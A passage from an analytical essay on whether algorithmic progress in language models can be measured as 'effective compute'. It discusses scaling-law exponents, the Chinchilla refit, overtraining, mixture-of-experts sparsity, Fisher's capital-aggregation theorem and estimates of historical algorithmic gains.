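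The two exponents are only an illustration. The studies used different data and different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), and losses per token aren't directly comparable when the tokens differ, so no one could read a single model's loss off both curves. The exponent of 0.093 also comes from networks of at most 29 million parameters, tiny for a language model. Even studies with the same tokenizer and similar data vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 in earlier work, which would mean that halving the loss takes between 700 and 1,900 times as much compute.

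Their own experiments give a cleaner comparison, because they trained the LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data and with the same tokenizer as the transformer. The LSTM had an exponent of 0.067, so a halving would take about 31,000 times more compute.

Doubling compute also fails to double effective compute when the two recipes follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose a new recipe has an exponent of 0.154 and an analyst measures it against a reference recipe with an exponent of 0.093, on the same data and with the same irreducible loss. Doubling compute cuts the new recipe's reducible loss by about 10%. The reference recipe would need about three times the compute for the same cut, so a developer that only doubled its hardware would be credited with tripling its effective compute. With the recipes swapped, the credit would be only 1.5 times. Under power laws like these,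 equal exponents are also required for ratios of effective compute to be the same whichever recipe is the reference.

An analyst can keep one reference recipe forever, which makes the series consistent, but the figures then measure only how much compute that recipe would need. They are growth rates of compute only for someone who would actually use it. Alternatively, the analyst can update the reference as methods improve. Statisticians do something similar with price and quantity indexes, and Diewert recommends moving the base forward each period because index formulas nearly agree when the changes between periods are small. For effective compute, updating the reference in this way, or chaining, makes the result depend on when the switch happens. If the analyst used g = 0.093 for the first half of the halving (in logarithms) and 0.154 for the second half, the total gain would be about 390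 times. An earlier switch would lower it and a later one would raise it.

### When no amount of compute is enough

A new model's effective compute is undefined if the model performs better than the reference recipe's asymptote, because no amount of compute would let the reference recipe match it. Gundlach and colleagues include this edge case in their definition of the compute-equivalent gain.

Their formula for the Chinchilla law shows how the number behaves on the way there. A loss of L corresponds to

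5.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP.

| Loss | Equivalent Chinchilla compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 1.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.8 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.7 | 5.4 × 10³² |
| 1.69 or less | none |

The first 0.1 reduction in loss multiplies effective compute by about 13, the second by 67 and the third by nearly 6 million. A loss of 1.7 corresponds to about 40 billion times the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as a 2023 training budget. The compute equivalent therefore becomes too large for anyone to use long before the loss reaches a level where no equivalent exists.

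A model's loss can fall below the asymptote of a pretraining law because the asymptote is an estimate. The true value should be the unpredictability of the text itself, which is the same for every recipe and is a floor for every model's loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, and a later team that refitted their data got 1.8. A model with a loss of 1.75 on that text would have an effective compute of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP according to the original fit, but according to the refit no amount of compute would reach that loss.

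Other asymptotes, such as the data term in the loss or the ceiling of an RL curve, depend on the recipe rather than the text. If a reference RL recipe levels off at 60% of problems solved, no amount of compute would bring it to 61%, so a model that solves 61% has no finite effective-compute value on that scale. The analyst can report that the model is beyond the scale's range or choose a better recipe as the reference.

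## Do model size and training tokens collapse into pretraining compute?

Model size and training tokens collapse into compute as long as developers choose the split between them that minimizes the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Many developers now choose a different split on purpose, and many newer models have a third input that a FLOP count doesn't include.

The last section used the Chinchilla law as a curve in compute alone, but it is really a function of two inputs. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

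L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants fitted to training runs. (This A is unrelated to algorithmic efficiency.) E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited text, assuming fresh text of constant quality.

Loss is always an index of model size N and training tokens D, but compute is a much more specific candidate. Compute is about 6ND, so it works as an index only if all models with the same N × D have the same loss.

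### The exchange rate between parameters and tokens

A small increase in N lowers the loss at a rate of αA/N^(α+1), and a small increase in D lowers it at a rate of βB/D^(β+1). Dividing the first by the second gives the number of tokens that replace one parameter:

MRS = (αA ÷ βB) × D^(β+1) ÷ N^(α+1).

Doubling both inputs multiplies this by 2^(β−α). The MRS therefore depends only on the proportions of the inputs if α equals β, and the law is homothetic in that case and no other. Raising the reducible loss to the power −1/α then gives

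(A × N^−α + B × D^−α)^(−1/α),

which doubles when N and D double. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio D/N, along an isoquant, that goes with a 1% change in the MRS. Here the MRS is proportional to (D/N)^(1+α), so the elasticity is 1/(1+α), or about 0.74 if α is 0.35.

For the product N × D, the marginal rate of substitution is D/N and the elasticity of substitution is one. Equal exponents make the Chinchilla law homothetic and so provide a well-behaved index, but its isoquants still differ from those of compute.

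*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* also treats scaling laws as a CES function, with an elasticity of about 0.83, but its inputs are compute and data. This is awkward if data means the tokens used in training, because compute already contains them. Replacing the parameter count N with C/(6D), where C is compute and D is tokens, turns the first term of the reducible loss into A × (6D/C)^α, which rises with D. At a fixed compute budget, more tokens mean a smaller model, so extra tokens eventually increase the loss. The CES interpretation therefore doesn't carry over from parameters and tokens, where it works, to compute and tokens.

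Some researchers use a variant that raises the sum of the two terms to a power. The power changes the loss on each isoquant but does not change the isoquants themselves, so the variant is homothetic under the same condition, α = β.

### The best split for a given budget

An extra parameter costs 6D FLOP, because training passes every token through it, and an extra token costs 6N FLOP. The price of a parameter in tokens is therefore D/N. The loss is lowest for a given budget where the MRS equals this price ratio, which simplifies to

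αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Together with C = 6ND, this determines both inputs:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA ÷ βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If we put these back into the law, N^−α and D^−β both turn out to be proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The two terms shrink together, and

L = E + K × C^(−αβ/(α+β)),

where K is a constant. This derivation never needed α to equal β. Along the expansion path, compute is a valid index of parameters and tokens whatever the exponents are. Unequal exponents only mean that the best number of tokens per parameter drifts as budgets grow.

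For a fixed amount of compute, one split between model size (N) and training tokens (D) gives the lowest loss, and every other split gives a higher loss. A scaling law in compute alone doesn't describe the loss at those other splits. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) notes that fitting such a law requires only the best loss at each level of compute, whereas fitting L(N, D) requires near-optimal losses across a broad set of model sizes and token counts.

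### Are the exponents equal?

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.339 and β at 0.285, which would rule out homotheticity. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered most of the original data from the colours of the points in a published plot and refitted the law.

| Constant | Original fit | Re-fit | Standard error of the re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
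| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original optimizer stopped too early because the team averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This also produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

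In the re-fit, the gap between α and β is 0.018, less than the standard error of either, so the data are compatible with a homothetic law. With the re-fitted constants, the best number of tokens per parameter falls slightly, from 23 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 16 at 10²⁶, whereas with the original constants it rises from 28 to 93 over the same range. The re-fit agrees much better with the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. It also raises the exponent on compute from 0.155 to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute instead of 88.

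The near-equality of the exponents depends partly on which runs are in the sample. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five outliers, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including them raises β to 0.452, with a standard error of 0.054, and the gap between the exponents becomes about twice that error. Such runs would be the most informative about substitution, so homotheticity looks like a fair approximation for ordinary proportions, but whether it holds at extreme ones remains open.

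Later work mostly finds that the best model size and the best token count grow at similar rates. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the best split directly for budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For standard models, the best model size (measured in FLOP per token) grew as C^0.542 and the best token count as C^0.458, which implies that α is about 85% of β if the Chinchilla form holds. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the law to ordinary language models and to diffusion models, which generate text by a different process, and found similar exponents for both. But it recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as many training tokens as Chinchilla scaling does, with a correspondingly smaller model. Two recipes can therefore have expansion paths with similar slopes (in logarithms) but different positions.

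A more serious problem is that the data may not determine the constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including the one from Besiroglu and colleagues. They searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and extrapolated the curves to up to 300 times the largest training run. Estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread is because the standard procedure misses the best fit. But on synthetic data, two fits that were both within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. An effective-compute figure read off an extrapolated curve has the same ambiguity, even for a model exactly on the expansion path.

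### A small model with a lot of text

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

With the re-fitted constants, the parameter term of this model's loss is 0.173 and the token term is 0.032, which sum to a reducible loss of 0.205. The two terms would be nearly equal on the expansion path, so the model has far too few parameters for its compute budget. The table compares it with two models on the path.

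| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.02 |
| The cheapest model with the same loss | 34 billion | 0.64 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.02 |
| The best model for the same FLOP | 81 billion | 1.5 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.97 |

If the reference recipe is compute-optimal training, the small model's effective compute is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18% of what its developer used. Even with unlimited training tokens, the parameter term would keep effective compute below 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than half of what the developer has already used.

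The original constants give 40% instead of 18%. Both figures are extrapolations, since the longest runs used to fit the law had 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the number here. A heavily overtrained model has less effective compute than its FLOP count, but the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

Small departures from the path matter much less. According to the re-fit, a model with half or twice the optimal number of parameters for its compute budget performs like a compute-optimal model trained with 84% of the FLOP. The figure falls to 66% when the number of parameters is off by a factor of three, and to 18% when it is off by a factor of ten.

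These percentages are the same at every budget. If all developers trained models at a tenth of the best size, the loss would still follow a power law in compute, with the same exponent and a larger K, so compute would remain a valid index of those models. Compute becomes less reliable as an index when models on the same chart are overtrained to different degrees, or when overtraining increases over time. A developer that moved from the best size to a tenth of it while using five times as much compute would increase its FLOP but slightly reduce its effective compute.

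### Why developers overtrain

Developers accept this because inference, or running the finished model for users, also takes compute. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) describes a trend towards using more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. Tian and colleagues consider overtraining so common that they trained their experimental models on over three times the optimal number of tokens to imitate it.

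Processing a token with a trained model takes roughly 2N FLOP, a third of what it takes in training. The 8-billion-parameter model took 5.9 × 10²³ more FLOP to train than the 34-billion-parameter model with the same loss, but it uses about 5 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP on every token it processes for users. This reduction offsets the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, which is fewer than the smaller model was trained on.

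The expected amount of use therefore belongs in the choice of split. If a developer expects to process T tokens after training and minimizes the total, 6ND + 2NT, the condition for the best split becomes

αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × βB/D^β.

When T is zero, this reduces to the earlier condition. As T grows, each parameter adds more to the total cost relative to a training token, so the best model gets smaller. With the re-fitted constants, 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens are the best split for a developer that expects to process about 190 trillion tokens. The model may therefore minimize the developer's total cost even though it uses training compute inefficiently. Even if the Chinchilla law were exactly right and every developer minimized costs, training FLOP would still fail to rank their models because developers expect different amounts of use.

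### Parameters that training FLOP do not count

The approximation C ≈ 6ND assumes that every token uses every parameter, which is false for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. These models contain many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a token uses are called active parameters. Training compute is about six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer can add experts, and therefore total parameters, with almost no increase in training FLOP.

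These extra parameters do improve performance. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained MoE models with different levels of sparsity, the share of experts not used for a given token. At every compute budget they tested, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Two models with the same training FLOP can therefore differ in loss, even when each has the best split between model size and training tokens for its sparsity.

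Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a law that makes sparsity an explicit input:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j ÷ [(1−S)^δ × N^γ × G^η].

Here N is total parameters, S is the share of parameters that a token does not use, G measures how finely the developer divides the experts, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The last term combines all three inputs because the loss curves for different values of S and G spread apart as models grew.

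With their constants, the formula predicts different losses for some models trained with the same FLOP. For example, two models with 1 billion active parameters, 6 billion training tokens and G equal to 4 each take 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. If one has 2 billion total parameters and the other has 20 billion, the formula predicts a loss about 0.12 lower for the larger model. The smaller model would need about twice as many tokens, and so about twice the FLOP, to match that loss.

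Leontief's condition fails here too. Raising active parameters by 1% at constant sparsity helps as much as raising tokens by 0.55% in the model with 2 billion parameters, but only as much as raising them by 0.44% in the model with 20 billion. FLOP combine active parameters and tokens, but the exchange rate between them depends on sparsity, which FLOP leave out, so no index of those two inputs alone can be exact. Because tokens have their own term in the formula, total parameters, sparsity and expert size could instead form an index of effective model size.

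The precise rates are uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues estimate α at 0.105 (95% interval 0.104 to 0.106) and β at 0.207 (0.206 to 0.208), which at face value are far from equal. But of the eleven constants, the data determine only β and η individually. The others, including α, can shift together with little effect on the fit, so the interval for α covers only values near one solution.

Increasing total parameters adds very little FLOP, so a FLOP budget doesn't determine a best design within the range of the data. The fitted loss kept falling up to the highest sparsity that Sarkar and colleagues measured. On real hardware, however, the extra parameters require more memory and more communication between chips. Their performance model predicts that, on 512 chips, the design with the lowest loss for a given FLOP budget takes 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse design. When they fixed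 the hardware and training time instead of the FLOP, the best sparsity fell inside the measured range. An analyst therefore can't convert a developer's number of chips and training time into training FLOP without knowing the model's architecture.

One remedy is to convert an MoE model's compute into the equivalent for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Tian and colleagues found that the conversion factor grows with the compute budget. Their formula predicted a factor above seven at 10²² FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts. They tested a similar design with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while using less than a seventh of the compute. This supports a large factor at that scale, but using the same factor at all scales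 would contradict their measurements.

Even when a conversion matches models by loss, they can differ in how well they perform particular tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, perhaps because they apply less computation to each token.

Another approach is to keep the inputs separate. *SMELT* (2026) compares ordinary MoE models with models that run their middle layers twice, while closely matching FLOP per token, total parameters, and the memory a model needs for the text it has already processed. Running layers twice uses more FLOP, so the researchers made the layers narrower, then added experts to restore the total parameters. In one pair, the width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 and the number of experts per layer rose from 192 to 288. The models with repeated layers needed 6.8% to 18% less training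 compute to reach the same loss. Because size, tokens and sparsity were so closely matched, this saving must come mainly from the architecture.

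## Can a better algorithm be counted as more compute?

A better algorithm can be counted as more compute if it cuts the compute needed to reach any given performance by the same factor at every scale. Several small changes to the transformer since 2017 seem to come close to meeting this condition. The switch from LSTMs to transformers does not, and neither does the change in how developers split compute between parameters and tokens.

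### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than the single number people usually quote. The new training recipe with C/f(C) of compute performs as well as the old recipe with C. If f is 5 at 10²² FLOP, the new recipe needs only 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the old one at 10²².

Forecasters and developers often assume that f is constant. A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes an example from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. With a "compute multiplier" of two, a developer could get a model that scores 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The cost halves at both levels of performance.

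If loss keeps falling with compute, f is constant exactly when the two loss curves are a fixed horizontal distance apart on a logarithmic compute axis, whatever their shape. If f always equals k, the new recipe reaches each loss with C/k instead of C, so its curve is the old one shifted left by log k. Conversely, a fixed horizontal distance on a logarithmic axis is a fixed ratio of compute, so f is the same at every loss.

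For power laws with the same irreducible loss E, we can write the curves as E + A₁ × C^(−g₁) and E + A₂ × C^(−g₂). Setting the old recipe's reducible loss at C equal to the new recipe's at C/f gives

A₁ × C^(−g₁) = A₂ × (C/f)^(−g₂),

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/g₂) × C^(1 − g₁/g₂).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit as budgets grow, but it falls below one at small enough budgets, where the new recipe is worse than the old one. A developer who tested the new recipe only in small runs might reject it.

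Here C is the old recipe's compute. Analysts often start from the new recipe's compute instead and ask how many times more the old recipe would need to reach the same loss. That ratio grows as the new recipe's compute raised to the power g₂/g₁ − 1. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the ratio grows as the 0.28th power of the old recipe's compute but the 0.39th power of the new recipe's. Both powers describe the same gap between the curves. The second is larger because each cut in loss multiplies the new recipe's compute by a smaller factor than the old recipe's.

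### Fisher's theorem

Economists found a similar condition when they asked whether different types of machines can be added into one stock of capital. The best-known theorem on the subject comes from Fisher's 1965 article *Embodied technical change and the existence of an aggregate capital stock*, and he restates it in *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates* (1981).

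In the simplest setting, many firms make the same product, and each owns one kind of machine, which embodies the firm's technology and cannot move to another firm. Workers are identical, can move between firms, and are assigned to maximize total output. The question is whether total output depends only on total labour and a single number representing all the machines.

Fisher's answer assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a firm that doubles its machines and workers doubles its output. A single number for capital then exists if and only if all technical differences are capital-augmenting, meaning that a machine of any kind is equivalent to a fixed number of machines of some standard kind.

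The argument applies Leontief's condition, with labour as the outside input. An extra worker must add the same amount w to output at every firm, or moving workers between firms would raise total output. Under constant returns, an extra machine at a given firm adds an amount r(w) that depends only on w, so the exchange rate between machines at firms 1 and 2 is r₁(w)/r₂(w). Hiring more workers lowers w, so this rate is independent of labour only if r₁(w) is the same multiple of r₂(w) at every w. Under constant returns, r(w) also determines the firm's whole technology. The two firms must therefore have the same technology, except that each firm 1 machine counts as a fixed number of firm 2 machines.

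Suppose one firm's output is K^(1/2) × L^(1/2) and another's is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is machines and L is workers. When workers are scarce and an extra one adds 1 unit of output at either firm, a machine at the first firm is worth 0.65 machines at the second. When workers are plentiful and an extra one adds only 0.25, it is worth 1.3. The exponents differ, so no fixed factor converts machines at one firm into machines at the other.

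For AI, the recipe corresponds to the technology in the machine, and a constant f corresponds to the fixed number of standard machines. But the two settings differ in other ways. A training run normally follows one recipe, so nobody has to add FLOP spent on an old recipe to FLOP spent on a new one, or divide workers between them. Chips aren't tied to a recipe either, so a developer can switch them to the better one. Scaling laws also have steeply diminishing returns, whereas the theorem assumes constant returns.

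Fisher allows for functions that have constant returns only after capital is rescaled non-linearly. Machines can then still be combined into one number, but the value of an extra machine can depend on how many the firm already has. A scale-dependent f similarly rescales one recipe's compute to match another's. The theorem therefore gives the conditions for a fixed multiplier but doesn't rule out every conversion between recipes. It applies most directly to sums over many laboratories, such as a country's total effective compute, when the laboratories use different recipes and compete for the same researchers.

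### A constant rate fitted to historical models

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models assumes a fixed multiplier. Ho and colleagues start from the Chinchilla law and replace its parameters and tokens with effective parameters and effective tokens, each of which grows by a constant percentage a year. A model from a later year therefore behaves like an earlier one with more parameters and more text. Effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

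They fitted this law to about 231 models tested on three standard text collections, the Penn Treebank and two taken from Wikipedia. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating their estimates from 2014 to 2023 gave a 22,000-fold gain, though Gundlach and colleagues quote this figure as covering 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues multiplied that gain by a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute to estimate that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

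They called this extrapolation naive and noted that their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. The uncertainty also compounds over time. Over nine years, a 14.3-month halving time gives a gain of about 190-fold, while a 4.5-month halving time gives a gain of about 17-million-fold.

Ho and colleagues considered progress that changes the scaling exponents instead of multiplying the inputs. They compared versions of the scaling law by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The table gives the lowest average squared error for each version.

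| Version of the law | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Constant yearly multipliers (preferred) | 0.049 |
| Constant multipliers, and exponents that drift over time | 0.049 |
| Constant multipliers, and separate exponents for transformers | 0.050 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.063 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.063 |
| Constant yearly progress, with compute as the only input | 0.72 |

The scaling law leaves out changing exponents because the fitted changes were tiny and the multipliers accounted for most of the progress even in a version that allowed both. A version with only changing exponents did no better than one that assumed no progress.

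This supports using multipliers to summarize the data, but it is weak evidence that gains are independent of scale. The version with both kinds of progress predicts as well as the preferred one, so the data do not distinguish them. Compute budgets also grew over the same years, so a gain that grows with compute can look like one that grows with time. Smooth progress also describes the transformer poorly, because it arrived all at once. The version with separate exponents for transformers allows for a jump and predicts almost as well.

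The last row of the table is closest to the product form A × T, and it performs far worse than the rest. It ignores the split between parameters and tokens, even though their ratio varies by more than five orders of magnitude in the sample.

Ho and colleagues also measured more directly how quickly the compute needed to match each of three reference models fell. The halving times were 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months, whereas a constant yearly gain should give the same halving time at every level of performance. The samples were small, though, and the team preferred the statistical model partly because the direct results depended so much on the choice of reference model.

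### Training old and new recipes side by side

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by training old and new recipes on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to older designs. They trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) separately for each family.

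The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. According to the fitted exponents, lowering the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 98 times as much compute with the LSTM and 27 times as much with the modern transformer.

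This is good evidence against a constant gain across architectures, but it covers a narrow range. By the 6ND approximation, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the fitted curve doesn't reach a reducible loss of 2.5 until close to 10¹⁸ FLOP. So even the 29-fold figure seems to require some extrapolation.

Earlier studies disagree about whether scaling exponents depend on architecture. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 speech study by Droppo and Elibol, which also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, and other studies that found little change in exponents across architectures. Gundlach and colleagues' own curves imply a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. Ho and colleagues had estimated 7.2-fold for the transformer, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 46. In their law, transformers reduce reducible loss by a fixed percentage, so the estimate could hardly grow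 with scale, rising only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

### Correcting the split between parameters and tokens

A gain can also depend on scale when the architecture stays the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of a larger compute budget on model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the earlier error to small models, a failure to count some parameters and an unsuitable learning-rate schedule.

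Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute the correction saves. Assuming the original Chinchilla law is true, they work out the loss of a model whose compute is split by Kaplan's rule, then find how much compute would reach the same loss with the best split. Their formula gives the following gains.

| Compute used with Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
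| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

Around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules nearly agree, so the correction gains almost nothing. At larger budgets, Kaplan's rule trains the model on too little text. The data term of the loss then falls as C^(−0.076), about half as fast as the reducible loss under the best split, C^(−0.154). Once the data term dominates, the formula for two power laws applies, and the gain grows as C^(1 − 0.076/0.154), or roughly the square root of compute.

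These figures apply to a developer who follows Kaplan's rule exactly. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for models the size of Google's PaLM, while the formula above gives about 26-fold at PaLM's compute. One reason to prefer the lower figure is that Google didn't follow Kaplan's rule when it trained PaLM. With PaLM's compute budget, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it would call for 2.3 trillion parameters and 180 billion tokens, but PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which rule many past developers used.

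### From small experiments to a 3,360-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain over an LSTM at a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
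| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. In that case, the same discoveries would have given a developer with a frontier budget a gain over a hundred times larger than they gave one with a very small budget.

Because of scale dependence, the share of progress we attribute to algorithms rather than compute also depends on which we change first. If we change the recipe first, at a small budget, we attribute a gain of about 20 to algorithms, but if we increase the budget first, we attribute a gain of thousands to them. If f were constant, the order would not matter.

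The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 from Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, small innovations they didn't test or errors in their exponents could explain the difference. But both figures are so uncertain that the difference may not be real. Over nine years, the interval from Ho and colleagues implies a range of about 190 to 17 million, which includes 3,360.

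The largest transformer in the experiment took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, so its curve has to be extrapolated more than 60,000-fold to reach the target budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further. An LSTM that needed 3,360 times as much compute as the target budget would use about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is hundreds of millions of times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

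Over that distance, small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the curve's coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, partly because this also changes the predicted losses in the range they had measured. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case.

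Tuning could also affect the LSTM's exponent. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, although earlier work had recommended using dropout. Gundlach and colleagues therefore removed it throughout, and they used one-layer LSTMs because these scaled better than two-layer ones. But they found little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years learning to scale transformers. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, so the direction of the scale dependence is more trustworthy than the 3,360-fold figure.

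### How much of the historical rate is real?

If these exponents are about right, a statistical model can show steady algorithmic progress even when no one is inventing anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a world that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then makes the transformers bigger until 2025, with no other change. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as budgets increase, the method used by Ho and colleagues would attribute another tenfold gain after 2018 to algorithms.

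The essay concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, add up to less than 10-fold. This argument relies entirely on Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their result. The essay's author also claims no expertise in training language models. The logic of the example is sound, but how much it matters depends on the same uncertain exponents.

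The essay also points out a way to count the same improvement twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The chips then perform 1.5 times as many operations as they did at 40%, so an analyst who counts FLOP has already included the gain in T. Treating the repair as an algorithmic improvement and multiplying A by 1.5 would count it again.

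For this reason, falling training costs do not directly measure A. The essay cites nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The cost fell 600-fold, halving about every nine months. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better use of the hardware 2.5, better learning algorithms 5 and better data 8.

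On those numbers, the compute needed fell only 40-fold, halving about every 16 months. The essay's split is a guess, meant only to show that the reduction in cost is compatible with slower algorithmic progress. Researchers could settle part of the question by training GPT-2's architecture on nanochat's data, and nanochat's architecture on data like GPT-2's.

### Growth relative to which recipe?

The choice of reference recipe affects measured growth, and the effect can be extreme when the gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a sequence of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in the amount of compute. If their compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, as training budgets for notable models have, their compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twofold relative to a dense transformer.

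The 63% figure comes from the difference in exponents. If the gain rises as roughly the 0.35th power of the new model's compute, a 4.1-fold increase in compute raises the gain by a factor of 1.63. The recipe doesn't change during the sequence, so a developer of transformers should not expect to get 63% more out of each FLOP every year.

Gundlach and colleagues found zero growth relative to dense transformers because they assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2. They took that figure from earlier studies and did not train any mixture-of-experts models themselves. If the gain increased with the compute budget, as Tian and colleagues found, the sequence would also show growth relative to dense transformers, though slower than its growth relative to the LSTM.

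### Smaller changes to the transformer

A constant multiplier is much easier to justify within one architecture. The modern transformer differs from the retro one in how it encodes word order, how it keeps internal values in a stable range, which mathematical function it applies inside each layer and how its learning rate falls during training. These four changes raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093.

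Taken literally, even this difference would make the gain grow with scale, but the gain would slightly less than double between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Treating the four changes as one constant multiplier would therefore give an error of less than a factor of two over that range, if the curves hold that far. For the switch from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the same calculation gives a more than 200-fold increase. Like the four changes, switching from the older optimizer SGD to AdamW, the transformer's default in these experiments, had little effect on the exponent, though the runs with SGD were less stable.

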